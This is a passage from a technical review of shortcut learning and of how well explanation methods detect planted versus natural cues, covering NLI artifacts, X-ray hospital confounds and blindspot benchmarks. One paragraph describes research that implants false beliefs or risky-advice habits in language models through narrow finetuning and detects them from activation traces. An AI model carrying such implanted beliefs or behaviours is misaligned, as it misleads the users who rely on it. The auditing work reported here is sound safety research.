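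An autumn scene is much more like a natural shortcut than a yellow square is, since its colours and shapes differ in every photograph. The effect was also less consistent, as we would expect if variation makes a cue harder to learn. But the researchers still created the correlation by removing autumn from all the other classes. This made the context 100 percent pure and kept the network from learning during this training that autumn is irrelevant. In an ordinary collection, some bears and bicycles would appear in autumn too. The experiment shows that networks can learn rare cues with natural content, but not how often they do so when nobody has removed the counterexamples. It included no test of explanation methods.

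### Predictivity and availability

A feature's purity and frequency in the data don't fully determine how much a network uses it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The tag in the corner of an X-ray may be less predictive than the state of the joint but much more available.

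To separate the two properties, they generated artificial data with a core feature that gives the right label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that is equally or less reliable. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, so that it accounted for more of the variation in the input. They then compared each network's decisions with those of a statistically optimal classifier, because some use of the shortcut may be justified and only the excess is a bias. Networks often preferred the amplified shortcut even when it was less reliable than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased, while linear models had relatively little bias.

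Their theory describes the trade-off for a very wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, from the dividing line to each class's average. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of 1.28, compared with 0.84 at 80 percent and 0.25 at 60 percent. A cue that is right 60 percent of the time therefore outweighs one that is right 90 percent of the time if its amplification is more than about five times as large. A cue that is right 80 percent of the time needs only about one and a half times the amplification. The theory predicts which feature has more influence but not by how much. Under the same analysis, linear networks have no bias of this kind.

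Hermann and colleagues found similar behaviour in image classifiers. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. They also used photographs of birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. The network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. This reliance fell when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or took away the background's colour.

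Lowering the purity of a name in the actor experiments makes it less predictive, but the name is still a distinctive pair of words that GPT-2 can recognise without understanding the sentence. Likewise, a printed tag that predicts the label correctly 80 percent of the time may be a stronger cue than a faint difference between scanners that predicts it every time. Researchers who want an inserted cue to resemble a natural one also need to match its availability, which is harder because availability depends on the network and can't be calculated from the data alone.

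In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) varied the type of cue and its reliability. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and, in the ten-class task, added one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue matched the garment's class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of images, but the garment always determined the label. They tested each network on the garment alone and on the cue alone to see what it had learned.

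The corner square dominated at every level. Even when it was right only half the time, a network trained from scratch did better with the square alone than with the garment alone. When the cue was a background or tint, networks relied mostly on the garment at 50 percent, and the cue became clearly dominant only at 95 percent. The square was presumably much easier to learn because it always stayed in the same corner, while the garments varied in size, angle and position. Testing the parts separately doesn't show how a network combines them in a complete image.

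Insertion tests often use corner marks, and this experiment suggests that networks are unusually prone to rely on them. A network might not learn an equally reliable natural shortcut at all if it resembles a tint. When researchers lower a corner mark's reliability to make it more realistic, networks may still depend on it heavily, but this may not be true of a scanner's contrast.

Dembinsky and colleagues used these networks to study explanation-guided learning, in which people mark the relevant part of each image and training pushes the network to use it. They did not test whether explanations reveal a shortcut, but their results bear on what a heat map can prove. Training that penalized attribution outside the garment or matched the map to the garment's outline raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points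 when the cue no longer predicted the label. Adding training images that showed only the garment improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains were clearest for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which the researchers could remove without altering the garment. Removing the background does not remove a tint, because the tint also covers the garment. The researchers leave natural shortcuts to future work.

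### Marks that insertion may leave

A planted cue could also be easy to find because of how researchers planted it. Bastings and colleagues' nonsense tokens are an obvious case. BERT had never encountered "zeroa", so everything it learned about the token came from the shortcut. It had already learned to use a word like "fun" in many contexts, so the numbers that represent "fun" also serve other purposes. A method that works with the numbers representing each word may pick out the nonsense token more easily.

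Because the inserted tokens also appear in the training data, a test review containing "zeroa" is not unfamiliar to the model the way a review with deleted words would be. But "a charming and zeroa fun movie" is still a broken sentence, and the model may process it differently from a normal one. ActorCorr avoids both the nonsense word and the broken sentence. To measure how much these problems matter, researchers would have to train the same model once with a nonsense token and once with a familiar word in the same positions, then compare the results.

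*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) offers indirect evidence. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited film reviews after GPT-2 had been trained, adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to sentences without sentiment words and deleting the only sentiment word from others. There was therefore no planted shortcut, and GPT-2 was responding to words whose meaning it had already learned.

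They scored internal features instead of words, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many separate features, in this case 32,768. They tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the features that changed when they edited a sentence from randomly chosen others. SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.79 for added clauses but only 0.52, close to chance, for deleted words. The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletion pairs, compared with 70 percent of the addition pairs.

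Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The scoring formula may be another reason. With a linear classifier, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its current activity and its average activity. Most of these features are usually inactive, so their average activity is low. If deleting a word switches such a feature off, its activity falls close to that average, and its score in the edited sentence is near zero even though the deletion changed the feature's activity.

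An addition also puts at least three words at the end of the sentence, while a deletion removes one word that may be anywhere. The researchers measured the features at the last token, which an added clause is certain to affect directly. These differences in size and position may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.79 and 0.52. Deleting a clause from the end of a sentence would be a fairer comparison. Still, the experiment shows that a method can do well on inserted material and badly on another change that affects the model about as reliably. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that heat maps often miss the absence of a watermark. Insertion tests that score only examples with a visible cue do not measure this weakness.

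Training can change a model's internal activity even on inputs that contain no cue. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 language models that researchers had trained further on a single narrow subject to give them a known peculiarity, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. The models were built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model and its original version, then averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens.

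The researchers translated this average difference into words, which often named the subject of the training. For the cake model, the top results included "Culinary". They then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had been trained on. An agent with access to these traces identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details. The researchers think the models had overfitted to whatever all their training texts had in common. When they removed the trace, a model did worse on its special subject and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model then learned the intended peculiarity less well.

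The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may not realistically represent models that acquire their behaviour in broader training. A detection method could appear to find a planted fault when it has only detected the subject of a narrow training set. The same doubt applies to Cardozo and colleagues' classifier. Insertion tests on film reviews are less affected because their training data remain varied. In ActorCorr, when the cue's frequency is 0.3 percent, more than 99 percent of the training reviews contain no planted name, so any such trace of the training subject should be much fainter than in a narrowly trained model.

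## What shortcuts look like in real datasets

Researchers who plant a cue decide how pure, common and visible it is. To choose realistic settings, they need to know what natural shortcuts look like. The evidence comes from a handful of datasets in which people found shortcuts after the fact. This sample is biased toward cues that people can notice or name, but most of the shortcuts in it still differ from a planted tag in several ways.

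### Habits of the people who wrote the data

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). To create two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI correctly, even though solving the task properly requires the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 percent.

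The researchers attribute this to the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, workers often added a negation, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged these replacements, since their example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly linked to entailment in SNLI. The word "cat" is linked to contradiction, probably because many of the original captions describe dogs.

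No single word accounts for the 67 percent. The five words most strongly linked to contradiction in SNLI each appear in only 0.1 to 3.2 percent of contradictions. Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. There is no obvious way for a heat map to show that a model relied on length, because every word contributes to it. In the usual insertion test, one cue decides every test example, but a model trained on SNLI may combine dozens of weak cues, and an explanation that identifies one of them reveals little about the rest.

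Removing a cue can also create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we delete every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed examples, so it becomes evidence against contradiction.

The same habits appear in *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset with sentences by ordinary writers and by experts. Negations make up all three of the words most strongly linked to contradiction in the ordinary writers' sentences, but only one of the top three in the experts' sentences. This supports the explanation that the cue comes from how people write under instructions, and suggests that its strength depends on who is writing.

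To test whether full models use such cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones. One standard model scored 92.6 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 71.3 percent on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the easy examples may also be easy for legitimate reasons, since "animal" does follow from "dog", as the researchers acknowledge. We also can't tell from the gap which word influenced a particular prediction, and we would need to know that to score an explanation.

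### A rating at the end of a review

Numerical ratings in film reviews are more like planted shortcuts, because they are short and easy to locate. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) used a language model to rewrite small parts of a review until a classifier's prediction changed. One review praised the characters, the acting and the comic moments and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" was enough to make the prediction negative.

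The researchers then looked for a pattern in the 902 of 5,000 reviews where the method had flipped the prediction with edits totaling at most 5 percent of the review's length. They compared how often the method edited each token with how often the token occurred. The method disproportionately removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" to turn predictions negative, and "4/10" to turn them positive. This is good evidence that the classifier uses ratings. It doesn't show how often ratings decide the prediction, because the researchers were looking for simple cues and selected only reviews where a small edit was enough to flip it.

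Ratings meet some of the five assumptions. The researchers know where a rating is, and a reader of a heat map would recognize it. But other evidence clearly matters too, since "horrible" and "enjoyable" are on the same lists of edited words. A rating is also the reviewer's summary of the whole film, unlike the nonsense pairs that Bastings and colleagues planted to imitate ratings, which have no meaning of their own.

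### The hospital behind the X-ray

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real version of the hospital tag. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 percent of the NIH X-rays. A neural network trained on both could therefore improve its predictions by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from.

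The researchers calculated how much this information is worth. They used the AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the actor-name experiments, with ties counting as half. If we rank films only by hospital, the formula becomes

AUC = ½ × (share of pneumonia films from Mount Sinai + share of other films from NIH)

With the totals for the two hospitals, this gives ½ × (0.915 + 0.799), or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 on their test films. A rule that uses no information from the lungs therefore ranks films quite well.

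The cue's purity is nonetheless only 34 percent, because two-thirds of the Mount Sinai films show no pneumonia. A film's hospital makes pneumonia much more or less likely but doesn't determine whether it is present. A model could use the hospital to shift its probabilities without changing its answers, and Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would miss that reliance.

To test whether networks use the difference, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets from the same films. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network did about as well on the Indiana films as on new films from the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. Because the researchers changed only how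 the disease was distributed between hospitals, this is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital. It doesn't show how much the shortcut contributed to any one prediction.

It is harder to decide which part of a film a heat map should highlight. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test films. The researchers divided films into 49 regions and mapped which ones revealed the hospital. Printed markers for the patient's left or right side could be especially influential, but so many other regions also indicated the correct hospital that the researchers had to subtract the average to make the markers stand out. Covering the marker would probably leave most of this information in the film. The map also shows only where a network can find this information, and the pneumonia network may use other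 regions.

Datasets on Covid-19 had a similar problem. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) uses 655 X-rays of Covid-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonia patients taken before Covid-19 emerged. A model could tell the two groups apart by any change in equipment or practice between the two periods. The paper also describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues, who concluded from heat maps and generated images that networks classified most X-rays by regions outside the lungs. A heat map that highlights those regions is a useful warning because they can't, anatomically, be evidence of the disease.

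### Cues that no viewer can see

Some natural shortcuts look like planted marks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists surgical markings on photographs of skin, and text markers and chest drains in X-rays, all of which are visible and stay in one area. But a chest drain is less arbitrary than a printed tag, because doctors insert it to treat a condition they have already found. It can be excellent evidence that a patient has the disease while being useless for diagnosing patients who haven't yet been treated.

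Achara and colleagues study a cue that people generally can't see. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, and if a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, they may use sex to predict it. The researchers' method, OSCAR, compares the heat maps of three networks. The audited network predicts the disease, a baseline network does the same after training on data balanced by sex, and a third predicts sex. OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images.

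If the audited network uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network. But the two may also agree simply because both look at the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore removes the part of each ranking that the baseline can predict and correlates what remains. For the audited network T, the sex network S and the baseline B, this partial correlation is

(r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

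where r_TS is the ordinary correlation between T and S, and so on. If r_TS is 0.6, r_TB is 0.7 and r_SB is 0.5, the result is 0.25 / 0.62, or about 0.4. A third of the apparent agreement disappears.

For chest X-rays, the partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the images. They fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. For photographs of faces, the correlations were negative when the task was to identify blond hair and the cue was gender. Achara and colleagues interpret this difference to mean that gender cues are localized in faces and sex cues are more diffuse in X-rays, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the film. They caution that this is a human explanation and may not describe how the networks work.

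An auditor can use OSCAR without seeing the cue, but must still suspect that the model relies on sex, have each patient's sex recorded and train two more networks. OSCAR combines heat maps from about a thousand test images, so its success doesn't show that a single map would reveal the problem. Although sex is a natural feature, the researchers created its correlation with disease by selecting patients. In the X-ray training set, 9,950 of 10,000 films showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it, so sex predicted disease much more reliably than the hospital did in Zech and colleagues' original data.

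### Disagreement about what counts as spurious

The planted tag is an easy case because everyone agrees that it has nothing to do with arthritis. People disagree about negations and ratings. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, find several definitions of "spurious" in research on language:

- A correlation is spurious if there is no real reason for it, like the one between "cat" and contradiction.
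- A correlation is spurious if it works for some examples but doesn't hold in new contexts.
- Every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since some context can reverse the meaning of any word.

The word "amazing" is real evidence of a positive review, so the first definition does not apply to it. But it misleads a model that can't handle sarcasm or negation, which makes it spurious under the third definition and possibly under the second. "Not" is even harder to classify, because people also use negation to contradict each other outside datasets, and no model can interpret "not good" correctly if it ignores "not". Yet a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the word appears has learned a shortcut.

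Schwartz and Stanovsky show why balancing individual words across labels doesn't remove every shortcut. Suppose the training data consist of "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive, and may then label "not very good" positive too. Balancing the pairs as well would remove the regularity that a model needs to learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

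They conclude that trying to remove every such correlation is a mistake, since people also rely on defaults. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they assume the question is about the present, although the answer would be different for an earlier year. Removing such defaults from a model would remove useful knowledge along with the shortcuts.

This dispute matters for testing explanations because an insertion test scores features as right or wrong. In "The film was not good", the word "not" may be important both to a sound model and to one with a negation shortcut. They differ in how they combine "not" with "good", which a list of important words can't show. It makes more sense to call a rule spurious than a word, so no mask of right and wrong words can serve as the answer key. An inserted cue avoids this problem only because it has no legitimate use.

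A film rating raises the same question. A rating of "4/10" in a review is excellent evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but it also lets a model predict that opinion without understanding the prose. An engineer has to decide whether the model's task is to predict the opinion or to understand the prose before she can call the rating a shortcut.

### Correlations that a model does not use

A model may not use a correlation even when people agree that it is spurious. In Achara and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal representation of the biased X-ray network with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was 0.909 for the balanced network, although that network was much more accurate on the patients for whom the biased one performed worst. Both networks encoded the patient's sex, so you can't tell from that alone which one relied on it.

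Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for a similar gap between the artifacts a dataset contains and those a model uses. The dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, has 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. The correct answers come from real documents, while a language model wrote all the wrong ones, so a model could learn to choose the text that sounds human. Xin trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of text using only surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. Its overall AUC was 0.562, slightly better than chance.

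Xin then trained one language model on the original questions and another on a version in which every answer had gone through the same rewriting process. To test them, she took rewritten questions and replaced one wrong answer with its original version. A model that had learned to recognize the origin of the text should do worse after this change. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so training on the original data had not made the model rely more on the cue.

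This result is weak evidence that models ignore the cue. Xin acknowledges that each model was trained only once, for just 60 steps, and neither learned much. They scored 21.2 and 23.3 percent on the rewritten questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model that has hardly learned the task has had little opportunity to learn a shortcut. With 900 test questions, chance variation could also easily hide a difference of a point or two. The design is more useful than the result because it tests whether models use the cue separately from whether the cue is present in the data.

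*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this separation to many cues at once. A language model proposes surface patterns in the data and writes a short program to detect each one. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether a classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. Finally, another language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the system measures how far the classifier's probability for that label falls.

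On MultiNLI, the system selected ten patterns. It classified nine of them as used by BERT and six as used by RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. The table shows five of the ten, and the falls in probability are for BERT. The three labels were equally common in the sample, so a pattern with no predictive value would have a purity of about 33 percent.

| Pattern | Label it points to | Purity | Share of that label's examples | Fall in probability after the edit | Judged to be used by |
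|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 39% | 88.5% | 15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 53% | 31.6% | 7.9 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 60% | 9.1% | 11.1 points | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 62% | 2.0% | 6.7 points | BERT |
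| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 83% | 1.0% | 7.4 points | Neither |

The least pure pattern has the largest effect. It is present in most entailed examples, though its purity is only 39 percent in a three-class task, which would make a planted cue look almost useless. It also has no particular location, since it depends on a comparison of the two sentences. The hospital cue also combines low purity with wide spread. Together, the two cases suggest that a single, perfectly reliable mark is a poor model of many natural shortcuts.

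The last row can't support Ravuru and Srivastava's inference that models don't necessarily use strong correlations in the data. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing a negation, but only 27 edited examples passed the system's checks. They calculate that a test of this size would detect the effect about a third of the time. Their comparison of models is more convincing. For three patterns that BERT uses, the effect on RoBERTa was below 3 points in every training run, even though the data and the edits were the same for both. An answer key for a natural cue therefore has to be specific to a model, just as rare actor names required a separate check for each model.

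The verdict also depends on what an edit preserves. In film reviews, the system identified words such as "stupid" and "excellent" as strong predictors of the label, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than a point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava say this is the right result because such words express the sentiment itself. But the edits had to keep the sentiment, so the rewritten reviews still contained good evidence for the same label. BERT may therefore still have relied on "stupid" in the original review, and a heat map that highlights the word may be perfectly faithful.

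In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the same system classed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious, and they had the largest effect of the ten patterns it found. Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic. The system can measure how much a prediction depends on a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the prediction should depend on it.

### Editing the input to measure reliance

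An edit of this kind is called a counterfactual, because it shows what the model would have predicted if the input had been different. For natural data, it is the closest thing we have to ground truth about which cues a model uses. If an edit changed only the cue, a change in the prediction would prove that the model used it, but in practice an edit usually changes other things too.

We might remove the negation from "A woman is not taking money" by writing "A woman refuses money". The new sentence still contradicts the premise about selling sticks, but it is shorter and contains a rarer word. Removing the overlap between two sentences takes much more rewriting. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label, but those edits may still have changed other features of the text.

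Natural cues also occur together. When an example contained several patterns, the system usually removed them all, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper bound for a single pattern. In the online comments, removing exclamations along with any other patterns present lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points. Removing the exclamations alone had no statistically significant effect. A researcher who used the 24-point figure as ground truth would wrongly penalize an explanation that gave the exclamations little weight.

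An edit that flips a prediction may also be one of several that would have worked. Ross and colleagues compared their automatic edits with people's edits to change the sentiment of 76 reviews. Both sets of edits flipped the classifier's answer, but the automatic edits changed, on average, only about 30 percent of the tokens that people had changed. One successful edit therefore doesn't give a complete list of the words that mattered. Their method also uses gradients to choose which words to replace. If gradients failed to pick out a cue, the method might never edit it, so the results would be a biased standard for comparing gradients with other explanation methods.

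Generative models can edit images in ways that would be hard to do by hand. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) use one to edit real chest X-rays according to written instructions, such as to add a mass in the upper right lung. They started with X-rays that showed no disease, added one finding at a time, and recorded how diagnostic models' predictions for the other findings changed. If a model's predicted probability of a hernia rises after an edit adds fluid in the lungs, its predictions for every disease may rise with any sign of illness.

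All four models tested showed such increases. Ark+, the model with the least evidence of shortcuts, raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles after the edit added a lung mass. This natural shortcut differs from a tag in almost every respect, because the misleading feature is a real disease that the model should report, but under a different label.

Two radiologists checked 800 edited films for accidental changes. They judged 93 percent realistic and saw the requested finding in 89 to 99 percent of the edits for the six findings that Cooke and colleagues kept in the study. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 percent of the edits for most findings, and in 92 percent of those meant to add fluid in the lungs. Part of the models' response may have been a correct reaction to the enlarged hearts. Suppose a model without a shortcut predicts an enlarged heart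 with a probability of 90 percent when it is there and 10 percent when it isn't. If 40 percent of the edits enlarge the heart by accident, the average prediction rises from 10 to 42 percent.

This can't explain every result, because the radiologists mostly found no medically unrelated additions. Higher predictions for a hernia are therefore better evidence of a shortcut than higher predictions for an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the generator might also leave traces that a network can detect but people can't see. Running films through the generator without adding a finding would help measure this effect. The radiologists' high score for realism also lacks a control, because they saw no real films.

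Whether the rest of the patient's anatomy stayed the same also depends on the measure used. Measured by one network's internal features, the edited X-rays were more similar to the originals than later real X-rays of the same patients were, but measured by another network's features, they were less similar.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real and edited films together. It relied much less on unrelated diseases and became more accurate on real films, which suggests that the edits had exposed a real weakness. But because each edit added only one finding, the edited films introduced a new correlation into the training data, and the model learned to underestimate other diseases whenever one was present.

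## Studies that test planted and natural cues together

The most direct test of transfer would apply the same methods to models that rely on inserted cues and models that rely on natural shortcuts, with a known answer for both. Several studies come close, but in most of them the researchers also created the fault or correlation that was supposed to be natural.

### Planted faults in drawings and photographs

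A blindspot is a group of images that share a describable feature and on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. For the network that relies on the hospital tag, untagged films of arthritic knees are a blindspot. Blindspot discovery methods search for such groups by clustering images according to a network's internal representation and its errors, so nobody has to name the cue in advance. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

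Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, built a framework called SpotCheck to test these methods. Like SMERF, it uses simple drawn images, in which a network learns to detect squares among circles, rectangles and text. To create a blindspot, the researchers mislabel every training image in a group, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained networks were about 99 percent accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them, so the researchers had a complete list of each network's faults.

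They counted a blindspot as found if a method returned groups that each consisted mostly of images from the blindspot and together contained most of the blindspot's images. For drawings, "most" meant at least 80 percent. They then repeated the experiment on photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO and lowered both thresholds to 50 percent. The table shows the average share of blindspots that each method found.

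| Method | Drawings | Photographs | Photograph rate as a share of drawing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 18% |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 59% |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 21% |

The success rates for drawings did not hold for realistic data, even with the easier thresholds, and lowering them all uniformly would not have predicted the new rates. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the rates for drawings as estimates for realistic data.

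The ranking carried over better, since only the middle two methods changed places. But a random ranking of the four methods would match the original this closely one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible rankings differ from it by at most one swap of neighbours. The swap is partly due to how the images look. Domino represents them with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and CLIP probably suits photographs better than drawings of squares.

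Plumb and colleagues put more weight on the trends, which held in both settings. The methods generally found a smaller share of a network's blindspots when it had more of them, and they had more trouble with narrowly defined blindspots, such as "elephants with people", than with broader ones, such as "zebras". The researchers' own method, PlaneSpot, clusters images on a two-dimensional map, and this also worked on photographs.

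However, the researchers also planted the faults in the photographs, again by mislabelling every training image in the chosen groups. The networks learned all the intended blindspots in 65 of 90 set-ups, and the main comparison uses only those 65. The comparison therefore tests whether findings transfer from drawings to photographs when the faults in both are artificial. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether artificial blindspots differ from natural ones.

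Experiments with drawings suggest that planted blindspots might differ from natural ones. When researchers left a group out of the training data entirely, none of 50 set-ups produced the intended blindspots. When they flipped each label in the group with a probability of 30 percent, 5 did. Only mislabelling the whole group always worked, but that is unlikely to happen by accident in real data. Natural shortcuts often arise because counterexamples are missing or rare, as when a hospital has few untagged X-rays of arthritic knees.

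The researchers also informally examined blindspots that earlier work had found in large photograph collections. Several of these formed visible groups on the two-dimensional map, but many were small or oddly shaped, and a standard clustering algorithm would probably not have found them. One blindspot consisted of ties without people, and its pictures of cats wearing ties lay apart from its other pictures. This weak evidence suggests that natural blindspots may be harder to find than planted ones.

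### Inserted and natural artifacts on skin images

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing planted cues with natural ones. It uses ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images in which other researchers had labelled seven natural artifacts, including rulers, band-aids and reflections. It adds two planted artifacts, a microscope lens and a timestamp.

They compared methods that take a list of labelled concepts and estimate how much each one matters to a network. One, the linear probe, counts a concept as important if a simple classifier can predict it from the activity of one layer. But a network may not use what a layer encodes, as Achara and colleagues' results on patients' sex showed. A probe may also succeed because the concept often occurs with something else the layer encodes.

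ICON, the researchers' own method, instead divides up the variation in a layer's activity. It finds combinations of concepts that vary together with patterns in the layer. Within each combination, it adds the concepts in order of their weight and credits each only with variation that the earlier ones have not explained. The concepts include the diagnosis as well as the artifacts. Suppose the lens alone explains 30 percent of the variation and the timestamp alone explains 25 percent, but the timestamp adds only 1 point once the lens is included. ICON then credits the lens with 30 percent and the timestamp with 1 percent. It reports the unexplained variation as a separate share.

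The researchers trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with an inserted lens from 0 to 90 percent and adding the lens to no other images. They measured each network's reliance on the lens by how much accuracy it lost on test images without inserted lenses. This loss rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points across the nine networks trained with inserted lenses. The lens's share of the total importance that ICON assigned to concepts in the final output rose from about 0 to 43 percent.

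In two further tests, the cue's correct importance was zero. The researchers took the network trained on images without the lens and audited it on images where the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens an importance of less than 1 percent in the last two layers. The probe gave it up to 12 percent as the correlation rose, and two methods based on concept activation vectors also gave it substantial importance. The results were similar for a timestamp that often appeared with the lens but was absent from every network's training images.

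In these tests for false alarms, the correct answer of zero is an assumption, because a network can react to an artifact it has never seen, for instance if the lens hides part of a mole. But it can't have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, so a method that reports this association as a shortcut is wrong.

None of the three tests scores the natural artifacts, because nobody knows how much the networks relied on them. The study therefore shows that ICON can pick out a planted artifact from a list that includes natural ones, but not that it detects both equally well. The natural correlations were also weaker, and the examples Rane and colleagues give, 0.16 to 0.22, are all below the lowest correlation for the lens. At that lowest level, with the lens on 10 percent of melanomas, the network's reliance on it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so reliance on the natural artifacts may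 have been too slight to measure by its effect on accuracy.

Results also depend on which layer is tested. Early layers encoded the lens in networks with and without the shortcut, but only networks with the shortcut still encoded it near the output. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) reports that shortcuts spread over a whole image appear differently across layers from those confined to one area. A layer that reveals a lens may therefore be poorly suited to detecting a scanner's contrast.

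### Brain scans without an answer key

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON and the probe to two networks with natural shortcuts. Both used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One distinguished people who said they binge-drank at least weekly from people who said they never did, with 60.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

ICON attributed this network's output mainly to the participants' sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the sample. The probe ranked sex highly too, but also gave importance to body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking itself. To find out which account was right, the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3 percent, so about two-thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing had disappeared.

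This supports ICON's finding that sex was a shortcut but leaves some doubt about the rest. With about 1,200 test participants, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the remaining 3.3 points are probably not due to chance alone. They may come from a real sign of binge drinking or from another shortcut, so using the probe to look beyond sex may not have been entirely wrong. The new network also learned from different data and may work differently from the audited one.

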